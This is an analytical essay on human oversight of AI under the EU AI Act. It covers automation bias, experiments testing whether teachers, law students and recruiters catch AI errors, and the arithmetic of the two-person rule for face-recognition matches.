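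According to the psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier summarise, automation bias has many causes, including tiredness, workload, training, screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, and the council controls almost everything else, yet only the company has an explicit duty under the Act to enable awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the council has a similar duty for the causes it controls, because what counts as "necessary" competence and support under Article 26(2) should depend on Article 14.

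They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement, for example by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and doing nothing more. They argue that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a warning that has no effect should not be enough. I find this reading persuasive, since a duty to warn would otherwise achieve very little, but no court can apply it to the council before the rules take effect.

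American courts have tried to reduce racial and gender bias by showing decision-makers on-screen reminders, slowing the pace of decisions, simplifying tasks and keeping records that can reveal patterns over time. Laux and Ruschemeier mention these efforts as a precedent, but add that automation bias is mostly a problem of attention rather than social prejudice. A slower pace therefore looks more promising for the recruiter than reminders.

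Too much caution can also do harm. The software company might protect itself by expressing doubt about every ranking, and the recruiter might then override good ones. These mistakes would hurt both the council and the applicants who lost an interview. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's silence on algorithm aversion may reflect a choice to tolerate such errors as long as people remain in control.

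Automation bias would be difficult to prove in court. One bad decision by a recruiter is weak evidence, because attentive recruiters also make mistakes. Re-enacting her work as an experiment would probably cost too much, and there is no standard test yet that courts could rely on. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect psychologists to testify about the conditions she worked in. Time stamps could help, for example if they show that she spent four seconds on each application. But in some cases the council only has to keep its logs for six months, and a dispute can easily last longer.

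### Green's proposal to test first

In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green proposed a much stricter rule for public agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, then show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. People outside the agency would review both claims before the agency could use the algorithm.

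Under the AI Act, the council can buy the software, appoint a recruiter and wait for complaints. Green's proposal would require it, before adopting the software, to explain why it needs a ranking and then run a trial to measure how many of the software's mistakes recruiters catch. If they caught few, the council could not use their presence as a reason to adopt the software.

Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier describe such testing as a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere. They suggest that the standards should at least refer to current research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. A checklist would be much cheaper, but it would assess the recruiter's working conditions rather than her performance.

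The other objection is that people disagree about the right answers, as in Laux's example of the four men and three women. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the software company's 80% rule would not bind the recruiter, because she has to protect the applicants' fundamental rights under EU non-discrimination law. Courts applying that law have paid more attention to context than to statistics. The company, the council and a judge could therefore mark the same test differently.

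Neither objection defeats the proposal. Some errors are uncontroversial, such as a ranking that overlooks an applicant's nursing licence, and the council could plant those. It could also measure the software's influence without deciding who deserves an interview. It would give two groups of recruiters the same applications but shuffle the software's rankings for one group. If that group's choices followed the shuffled rankings, the recruiters would be relying on the software even when its rankings were useless. The council should use old applications, so that nobody loses a job to a fake ranking. A council that can't afford a small trial like this may also be unable to afford the supervision the software needs.

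### Individuals or institutions

A group of overseers is much easier to test than one person. Suppose the council plants 20 errors among a recruiter's cases and she catches 16. Her true success rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92% (a 95% confidence interval), too wide a range to tell a good overseer from a mediocre one. If ten similar recruiters each get ten planted errors and together catch 80 of the 100, the range for the group narrows to about 71% to 87%. The council can therefore learn whether its oversight works overall long before it can certify each recruiter.

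This supports Green's broader view that responsibility for oversight should rest with institutions more than with individuals. The case is particularly clear for judges. A judge who receives an AI system's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending knows the law, but she usually can't examine the model or the statistics behind it. She also never learns what the people she detained would have done if she had released them. More generally, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, only another legal procedure can establish whether a ruling was correct. A requirement that each judge prove her competence as an overseer of AI would therefore be nearly impossible to meet. The same is true of many other officials who make discretionary decisions, such as asylum caseworkers.

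A court administration is in a better position because it can employ statisticians, compare thousands of decisions, notice if judges follow the estimates more closely when they are busy, and stop using the system. But it can't know everything about the defendant in the courtroom, and grading judges on how they use AI could threaten their independence. The Act also assigns oversight to "natural persons", who must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". It makes sense for the institution to prove that the whole arrangement works and for the judge to keep the power to depart from the estimate. The Act only partly provides for this, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the AI system but not the people who oversee it.

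### Competence that fades

Overseers who start out competent may lose their skills over time. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that people working with AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The preamble of the adopted Act no longer contains this warning.

Before the council bought the software, its recruiter read all 300 applications for a vacancy and learned to recognise promising candidates with unusual careers. Now she reads only the 20 that the software ranks highest, so she rarely sees the good applicants it ranked low and stops learning which ones it misses. Her successor may never have learned to recognise them, although both could hold the same training certificate.

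Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual practice would suit this job well. The council could have its recruiters assess every tenth vacancy without the software and then compare their choices with its ranking. The extra time would reduce the savings that justified the purchase, but the exercise would keep the recruiters in practice and produce new evidence about the software's mistakes. Article 26(2) arguably already requires something like this, since overseers must *have* the necessary competence for as long as they do the job. Without repeated tests, the council is unlikely to notice when they lose it.

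## Experiments on whether overseers catch AI errors

The EU AI Act requires deployers to appoint competent overseers, but it doesn't require anyone to test them. The most direct test is to plant known errors in the AI's outputs and count how many the overseer corrects. The tester also has to count how often the overseer overrides correct outputs, because those mistakes hurt people too.

### Why catching errors is only half of the score

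Suppose an AI system approves or refuses 200 benefit claims, and the tester knows that 20 of these decisions are wrong. The overseer reviews all 200.

| | AI was wrong (20) | AI was right (180) |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer overrides** | 12 errors corrected | 18 errors created |
| **Overseer accepts** | 8 errors missed | 162 correct decisions kept |

She caught 60% of the errors but also overrode 10% of the correct decisions. Because there were nine times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, she introduced more errors than she fixed. Now 26 decisions are wrong (8 errors she missed and 18 she introduced), compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed them.

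More generally, let *e* be the share of AI decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overrides. She reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). If 10% of the decisions are wrong and she catches 60% of them, she must override fewer than 12 of the 180 correct ones to reduce errors. The same overseer would reduce errors if the AI system got more than about one decision in seven wrong.

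This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If a missed error leaves someone without rent money and a needless override only leads to a small overpayment, 12 corrections may be worth 18 new errors. Before the test, the agency should decide how many new errors it will accept for each correction, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a number that its overseers meet.

Like the recruiter's test, a test with 20 planted errors shows very little about a single overseer. If she catches 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Narrowing this to about ten points either way would take around 90 planted errors, or some 900 cases if one in ten contains an error. A tester could plant errors more densely, but an overseer who meets a mistake in every third case will soon be more alert than she is on an ordinary day.

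### Teachers correcting an AI's grades

The closest thing to a large planted-error test of professionals is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), in which 1,339 teachers in Greek schools each saw one exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw a grade that was too harsh, for a pupil who had got four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and others saw one that was too lenient, for a pupil who had got one right and deserved a 2. A list showed the teachers which answers were correct. The only other difference was that some teachers were told a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the pupil deserved.

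A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points off. When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points off on average if they thought it came from a colleague, and about 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the averages were about 1.9 for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

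Monash Business School, where one of the researchers works, reports in *AI blind spot* that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whatever the source. That is true, but the rates were poor, and teachers' grades were still, on average, almost two points away from one they could have worked out by counting. Some teachers may have been generous on purpose, since several commented that a grade should take account of illness or learning difficulties. Disagreement about what a grade should reflect can't explain the effect of the AI label, though, because the teachers who saw it were chosen at random.

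It is less clear why teachers deferred to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people read strictness as a sign of competence, and they estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. But they asked teachers about their perceptions only after the grading. The teachers also rated the human grader as more able than the AI overall, even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent. Goulas and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and propose experiments that vary the AI's apparent track record.

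The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain because some of the estimates overlap. Nothing in this experiment suggests that younger, technically confident teachers with postgraduate degrees would catch more of the AI's errors, though an employer looking for a competent overseer might well choose one of them.

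Professional status did not help doctors in two experiments either. An AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, and the doctors could see from the results that the classification was wrong. In one experiment, the doctors failed to notice that the treatment did nothing. Their results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study, according to the health technology outlet DHInsights.

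The Greek teachers had all the information they needed, and no manager would have minded if they changed the grade. Their failure therefore looks like a lack of competence, specifically of attention and judgement rather than knowledge. They also had little reason to try hard, since the only reward for finishing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity.

Every grade the teachers saw was wrong, so the experiment measured how often they missed a wrong grade but not how often they would have changed a correct one. A teacher who distrusted all machine grades would therefore have done very well.

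### Law students checking an AI's reading of court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* measured both kinds of mistake. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's papers. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

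*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) begins with an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. The court should have refused in 4% of them, for example because the claim was too old, and should have awarded less money in about another 10%. In 32%, there were errors that the creditor should have had to correct before the ruling. These categories may overlap.

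The researchers then built a large language model assistant that reads the files, states whether each of seven requirements is met, and links every answer to a highlighted quotation or table in the original document. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave them 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students saw the assistant's recommendations and others worked alone.

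On the average requirement, students with the assistant were correct 5.3 percentage points more often and about a quarter faster. The results below are for the defects that should have stopped a judgment altogether.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defective cases rejected | 73% | 82% |
| Valid cases accepted | 82% | 91% |

Each group's 204 reviews included only 11 such defects, so the improvement in the first row amounts to catching one more. Most of the benefit is in the second row, where wrongful rejections fell from roughly 35 to 17 among the 193 valid cases. Reporting only the share of defects caught would have missed this.

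The assistant also made mistakes, and the students caught most of them. But they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone had judged correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, but across most of the requirements.

The most useful comparison for oversight is between the students using the assistant and the assistant alone, because it shows whether the human adds anything. The students did one to three percentage points better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements. On the seventh, which concerns whether the creditor asked for more money than in its original complaint, they did about two points worse. The students did better overall, but Worledge and colleagues do not claim that this advantage is statistically significant. The benefits overseer, by contrast, increased the number of errors from 20 to 26.

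The students did better than the Greek teachers even though both groups had a checklist, so a checklist alone is not enough. The students had more training, and they answered a series of narrow factual questions, each with a quotation they could check in seconds. The teachers gave a single overall grade, which is easier to shift towards a number already on the page. But we can't tell from the two studies which differences mattered, because the tasks, the people and the AI systems all differed.

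The law students had no backlog and no manager, so their results show what reviewers can do under good conditions. This is evidence about competence but not about incentives, and the results may not carry over to the court. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none on the requirements in the audit, although six had defects serious enough for rejection. The students were new to this work, yet even without the assistant they rejected far more of the defective cases. It seems unlikely that the experienced staff knew less than the students, but they had about four minutes and no standard checklist, while the students had ten minutes and an explicit one. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court itself.

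### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose between the two in each pair. Recruiters looked for applicants who would solve many sums in five minutes, and bankers looked for applicants who would repay a good part of a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done these tasks, so the researchers knew the outcome of each choice.

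One group of professionals decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. Male participants tended to favour women when they had no AI, but favoured men when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German participants still favoured Germans because they overrode the AI in line with their own preferences.

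Participants did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AI's influence on any single choice was weak, but it was always in the same direction, which is enough to disadvantage a whole group over thousands of applications.

Participants would have earned more by following the AI's recommendations. Bankers without AI got back about 109 points for every 100 they lent, and those with the generic AI got back 110. Following every recommendation would have brought in 120. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues acknowledge in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the gap may be exaggerated, because they did not check the AI on a separate set of applicants. But the participants' own choices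 were no better than random, so they had little to lose by following the AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants how much they had relied on the AI, and the answers were unrelated to how often they had followed it. An employer therefore can't replace testing by asking its overseers whether they depend too much on a system.

### Ignoring good advice

Other recent research suggests that people often err by trusting an AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong, but took its advice only 34% of the time if it was right.

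Since the AI was usually right, people's stubbornness led them to make about five times as many mistakes by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. The AI correctly disagreed with people in 21% of all cases, and they stuck to their wrong answer in about two thirds of these, or 14% of all cases. It wrongly disagreed with them in 13% of cases, and they gave in about a fifth of the time, or in less than 3% of all cases.

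The 80% figure also excludes cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, but people disagreed with it in only 13%. In the other 10%, no disagreement prompted anyone to look again. If these cases count as misses, people caught a little under half of the AI's errors. A planted-error test that uses only mistakes people easily recognise will overstate how well they catch errors.

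Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although two readings of the same scan will often share the same mistake. Training that only warned radiologists about automation bias could lead them to give the predictions even less weight.

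### When overseers put the employer first

After the experiment, the Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of the participants, seven of whom also joined group workshops. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

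This is the clearest sign of an incentive problem in any of the three studies, but also the weakest evidence. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common the attitude is, and they were describing what they would do rather than facing a conflict with a real employer. The experiment didn't test for the attitude, but it paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed and nothing for being fair, so its incentives resembled those of many companies.

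The interviewees also asked for guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Training and regular feedback could help with these problems. Neither would do much about loyalty to the employer, and better training might even teach a loyal recruiter which biased decisions were likely to attract attention. Changing her behaviour would require changing what the employer rewards or letting her report the problem to someone outside her chain of command.

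### Poland's job centres and the override rate

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Advisers could change a profile they considered wrong, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they had changed fewer than 1 in 100. The reasons included a lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

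Such a low override rate does not by itself prove that people were rubber-stamping, that is, approving the output without considering it, though critics of automated decisions often cite it as proof. Suppose advisers changed 10 of 1,000 profiles, an override rate of 1%. If only those 10 were wrong, the advisers made no mistakes, but if 200 were wrong, they missed at least 95% of the errors. A high rate is just as ambiguous. The benefits overseer who made things worse overrode 30 of 200 decisions (15%), while a perfect overseer of the same system would have overridden 10%.

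The rate can also miss corrections that were never recorded. An adviser who disagreed with a likely profile could have asked the questions again, or recorded the answers a little differently, until the formula gave the result she wanted. The system would have counted this as agreement.

The case against the Polish arrangement therefore rests on both the advisers' working conditions and how rarely they changed a profile. It is hard to believe that a simple questionnaire put 99% of people in the right group, or that advisers who had little time and whose managers discouraged changes corrected every wrong profile. But to estimate how many errors they missed, other advisers would have had to interview a sample of the same people, with enough time and without seeing the computer's profile, and choose a profile themselves.

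A planted-error test could also have separated the two kinds of problem. The job centres could have given advisers old files with known errors, first in a quiet room with no manager watching and then in their normal queue, where each change went on record under their name. Advisers who missed the errors in both settings would have needed training or better information. If advisers found the errors in the quiet room but let them pass in the queue, the cause would have been the workload or the managers. To find out which, the job centres could have kept the workload the same and hidden the names of the advisers who made changes.

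### What a proof of competence would contain

A usable test would draw its cases from the overseer's real work and include mistakes that the AI system makes. Goulas and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o to grade the exercises and checked that their planted errors resembled the ones it made. A test for recruiters should similarly include the unusual careers that the ranking software undervalues, along with some mistakes that people tend to make. Most cases should contain no error, as in ordinary work. The planted cases should look like all the others, and someone has to remove them before they affect a real person.

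The results should include how many errors the overseer caught, how many correct outputs she changed to wrong ones, and how the final number of errors compares with the number the AI would have made alone. The deployer should set a pass mark for each measure in advance. Few workplaces can plant 90 errors for every employee, so most would have to pool results across a team.

The test should also take place under a normal workload. If court staff usually have four minutes for a case, a result from a test that allows ten is a poor guide to how well they do their job. Testing people in their usual queue, on a Friday afternoon as well as a Monday morning, would give a less flattering but more useful figure. It would also capture some of the effect of incentives, provided managers don't know which cases are part of the test.

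An overseer's pass on a test of catching AI errors should expire, because people may come to trust a system too much as they get used to it, learn to ignore its warnings, or gradually work out when it is reliable. Yet Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions took account of such changes. Among other measures, they propose comparing the performance of experienced users with that of people seeing the AI's advice for the first time. They also propose taking the AI away from experienced users and comparing them with people who never had it, which would show whether the users' own skills had faded.

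Retesting is also necessary whenever the provider changes the system, even if the overseer has not changed. Suppose the benefits system used to get 40 of 200 decisions wrong. An overseer who catches 60% of errors and overrides 10% of correct decisions would have reduced the total to 32. The provider then releases a better version that makes only 10 errors in 200 decisions. If she catches errors and overrides correct decisions at the same rates, she now corrects 6 errors and creates 19, raising the total from 10 to 23.

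## The two-person rule for face recognition matches

If a deployer finds that its overseer misses too many errors, it can retrain her, replace her or add a second person. The EU AI Act makes the second person compulsory for remote biometric identification systems. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it.

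### What the two people have to do

The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines *remote biometric identification* as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The definition excludes one-to-one checks, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner. A passport gate that compares a traveller with the photo in her passport should also fall outside it, because the gate only confirms that she is who she claims to be. The definition also covers systems used outside policing, and the European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of software that finds public figures in media archives.

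Suppose a football stadium compares visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans, and data protection law allows this. A camera flags a man at the turnstile. Before a steward turns him away, two people must check the match and both conclude that he is the banned fan. Both need the same "competence, training and authority" that Article 26(2) requires of any overseer of a high-risk system.

Laux complained in 2023 that the Commission's proposal gave no reason why biometric identification needed two people. The preamble to the final Act says that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*. This explains why the check should be good, but not how using two people would achieve that. The recital also places few limits on who the two people can be. Both can work for the same organisation, and one can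 be the person operating the system. Automatic log entries can be enough to record what they did.

The operator who received the alert and a colleague at the next desk would therefore satisfy the rule. Much of the rule's value depends on whether the colleague knows the operator's answer before giving her own. Neither the article nor the preamble settles whether this is allowed, although the word "separately" suggests that it isn't.

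Article 14(5) applies from 2 December 2027, like the other high-risk rules for such systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, and systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The exception for police and borders

EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule if it considers the rule disproportionate there. False matches do the most harm in these fields because they can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, whereas a fan who is wrongly turned away loses an afternoon. The only reason the preamble gives for the exemption is the "specificities" of these areas.

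Consider a police force in a country that has dropped the rule. It has a photograph of a convicted man who has disappeared, and wants to search recorded camera footage for him. The European Commission's text of Article 26(10) still imposes several duties:

1. The force must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, for permission. It can do so before the search or up to 48 hours later. If the answer is no, it must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search.
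2. It must limit the search to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence.
3. It must not take a decision that harms the man's legal position, such as arresting him, based solely on the system's output.
4. It must document the search in the police file and report annually to the regulators on its use of the system.

None of these duties replaces the second checker. The judge decides whether the police may search, possibly before anyone knows whom the system will pick out. The third duty requires something besides the output, but a force could argue that one officer's look at the two images is enough. The force also needs no permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This may well cover a robbery in which the police have a face on film but no name. A false match is especially dangerous there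 because it may be the only reason to suspect the person.

The law is stricter about live face recognition in public places. Police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people, preventing terrorist attacks or locating suspects in certain serious crimes, and an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission connects the ban on decisions based solely on the system's output with Article 14, so that two people would have to confirm a match before an arrest. It is unclear how this fits with a national law that treats the two-person rule as disproportionate. However, a country that wants live face recognition has to pass a law permitting it, and could use that law to keep the second checker.

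Without the two-person rule, border agencies have fewer other duties to meet, because the requirement to get permission concerns people suspected or convicted of crimes. An agency that compares travellers with an immigration watch list would still need a competent overseer under Article 26(2), but one would be enough. The full rule is therefore certain to apply only to deployers outside these fields, such as the stadium and the media archive.

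### What a second checker adds

Suppose the stadium's system raises 1,000 alerts in a season, and 100 of them are true matches. Each checker confirms 90% of the true matches and mistakenly confirms 20% of the false ones. The table shows the results under different rules.

| Who has to confirm | False matches confirmed (of 900) | True matches confirmed (of 100) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
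| One checker | 180 | 90 | 810 |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 36 | 81 | 945 |
| Two checkers, partly shared errors | 108 | about 86 | about 878 |
| Any two of three checkers, independent errors | about 94 | about 97 | about 904 |

If the two checkers make their mistakes independently, the second confirms only 36 (20%) of the 180 false matches that the first confirmed, so the stadium turns away 144 fewer innocent people. But the second checker also rejects 10% of the 90 true matches that the first confirmed, so nine more banned fans get in. Leaving aside the cost of the extra staff, requiring both to agree is worthwhile if admitting a banned fan is less than 16 times as bad as turning away an innocent one (144 ÷ 9 = 16).

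This ratio depends heavily on how accurate the software is. If half of the 1,000 alerts were true, the second checker would prevent 80 false confirmations and lose 45 true ones, so the ratio would be less than two. As face recognition improves, the second person may do more harm than good, just as an overseer who is useful with a weaker AI system can be harmful with a better one.

The third row assumes that the second checker repeats 60% of the first's wrong confirmations, so 108 false matches get through. In general, if each checker is wrong in a share *p* of cases and their errors have correlation *r*, both are wrong in a share *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.2, both are wrong in 4% of cases when their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and in 20% when their errors are identical (*r* = 1), in which case the second checker adds nothing. The 60% in the third row corresponds to *r*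 = 0.5.

Shared errors can also reduce risk. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses the same 20% error rate to show that sharing errors raises the risk of harm from 4% to 20% when both judges must err to cause it, but lowers the risk from 36% to 20% when one error is enough. The first case applies to an innocent fan, because a steward turns him away only if both checkers are wrong. The second applies to a true match, because one mistaken rejection is enough to lose it. If the checkers' wrong rejections are also correlated at 0.5, they confirm about 86 true matches instead of 81.

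With these shared errors, the second checker prevents 72 false confirmations and loses four or five true matches. The trade-off is as good as before, but the stadium pays the same wages for half the effect.

### A veto is different from a vote

Laux argued that two people are almost always too few to improve judgement by pooling their opinions, and suggested adding a third. The usual mathematical argument for larger groups is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In its simplest form, it assumes that

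- there are two possible answers, and one of them is right;
- every voter has the same chance of being right, and this chance is above 50%;
- voters make their mistakes independently of each other;
- everyone votes for the answer they believe is right, and the majority decides.

Under these assumptions, an odd-numbered group of three or more is right more often than any one member, and a big enough group is almost certain to be right. If each person is right 70% of the time, a group of three is right 78.4% of the time, a group of five about 84%, and a group of eleven about 92%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, voting makes things worse, and a group of three is right only about 35% of the time.

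Two voters are no more accurate than one. If each is independently right 70% of the time, they agree on the right answer in 49% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 9% and disagree in the other 42%. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree brings their accuracy back to 70%, so Laux is correct about votes. But even a pair can gain accuracy if the checkers give numerical scores instead, because averaging two independent and equally reliable scores would reduce the typical error by roughly 30%.

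Article 14(5) gives each checker a veto instead of having the pair vote, since any disagreement counts as a "no". In the stadium, this raises the number of correct decisions from 810 to 945. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because 900 of the 1,000 alerts are false. A checker who rejected every alert would be right 900 times. If 900 of the alerts were true instead, the vetoes would lower the number of correct decisions from 890 to 825.

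Three checkers deciding by majority confirm about 97 true matches and about 94 false ones, compared with 90 and 180 for a single checker. The double veto is much better than the majority rule at protecting innocent fans, but much worse at catching banned ones. A stadium might reasonably prefer the veto, and a police force searching for an abducted child might prefer the majority.

The third person could decide only the alerts on which the first two disagree, about 306 of the 1,000, and the results would be the same as under majority voting. This would arguably comply with Article 14(5), since two people would still have confirmed every match that the stadium acted on.

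The article doesn't say what should happen when the two people disagree. An operator whose colleague refuses to confirm a match could therefore ask another colleague, and then another. If he may ask up to three colleagues until one agrees, and their errors are independent, about 88 false matches get through instead of 36. The log would show two names each time. A deployer can prevent this by deciding in advance who the second checker is and whether anyone may overrule her refusal.

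### Why two people make the same mistake

Face recognition software selects people who look alike, so a false alert often shows someone who resembles the banned fan. Both checkers then look at the same two images, which may be badly lit. Their errors will be correlated even if they never speak to each other.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, measured how much such correlations matter in medicine. They gave 336 medical trainees in a Chinese teaching hospital 30 lung scans each and asked them to decide, working alone, which showed cancer. They then combined the answers into simulated committees of three that decided by majority, and compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors had been independent.

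| Use of AI | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, the committees achieved only about a third of the improvement that independence would have brought. Committees whose members had AI advice during diagnosis came much closer to the independent result, even though all three members saw the same recommendation. One likely reason is that when the AI was wrong, trainees who had advice only during diagnosis disagreed with it about two thirds of the time, so the members did not all repeat its mistakes. Committees of people who accepted nearly everything the AI recommended would presumably have done worse.

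Trainees who learned with the AI and then worked without it showed the opposite pattern. They were individually better than trainees who had never used it, but the mistakes of those on the same committee were less independent. A stadium that trains both checkers on examples marked by its own face recognition system might therefore get two better checkers who make more similar mistakes. The size of the effect could be quite different for experienced people comparing faces, because the trainees were beginners and half of their scans showed cancer, whereas only a tenth of the stadium's alerts are correct.

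Beaumaster and Schrater mainly study AI systems, but also examine three large sets of human judgements. In the set most similar to checking faces, 2,442 people judged which emotion was portrayed in short video clips. Three people judging the same clip were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The ratio was also 2.7 for people forecasting world events, and 39 for people labelling small photographs.

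Choosing better people does not solve this. Among the most accurate tenth of the forecasters, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three of them were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Skilled people avoid the easy mistakes, so the errors they still make tend to fall on the same hard cases. A deployer that multiplied its checkers' individual error rates to estimate how often they would all be wrong would therefore be most overconfident about its best team. This analysis of the human data was exploratory, but the same thing happened with language models, whose copies shared most of their remaining errors. Article 14(5) already rules out an AI system as the second checker, because it requires two "natural persons".

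### Different people, and answers given in private

Laux cites research suggesting that diverse groups can do better because their members' biases cancel out, and notes that Meta's Oversight Board draws its five-member panels from varied backgrounds. Diversity helps only if it changes which mistakes people make. Many people find it harder to tell apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, so two checkers from the same group may both confuse the same two strangers from another group. A checker from the strangers' group might see the difference. Diversity doesn't help when the image is too blurred for anyone to tell the faces apart.

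A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if her mistakes differ from the first checker's. Suppose the stadium can pair its first checker with one of two colleagues. One wrongly confirms 20% of false matches but repeats 60% of the first checker's mistakes. The other wrongly confirms 30% but errs independently of the first checker. The first pair would let 108 false matches through and the second pair 54. The stadium would still have to check how many true matches the less accurate colleague rejects.

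Conversation can undo this advantage. If the operator says "that's him" as he passes the images to his colleague, she may be unsure but confirm the match partly because of his opinion. A supervisor then sees two confirmations and takes them as strong evidence, although only one person decided from the images. Among the forecasters that Beaumaster and Schrater studied, pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no more errors than others. The organisers may not have assigned teams at random, so teammates may have been similar from the start, and the comparison does not prove that seeing the forecasts caused the shared errors. But it suggests that hiding the first checker's answer from the second is a higher priority than making sure they were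 trained separately.

Showing the second checker only the alerts that the first has confirmed saves time, since she has 270 cases to check instead of 1,000, but she then knows that a colleague has already said yes to each one. The stadium could mix in some alerts that the first checker rejected, as DWP mixes control cases into its fraud reviews. Discussion is still useful once both have recorded their answers, because one may have noticed a scar that the other missed. A record of who changed their mind would show whether discussion improves decisions or merely produces agreement.

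### Bribes, pressure and power

Collective decisions are also supposed to protect against dishonesty, as in Braithwaite's jury. The two-person rule protects against a briber who wants an innocent rival turned away, because he must bribe both checkers, but not against one who wants to get a banned fan in, because either checker can block the match alone.

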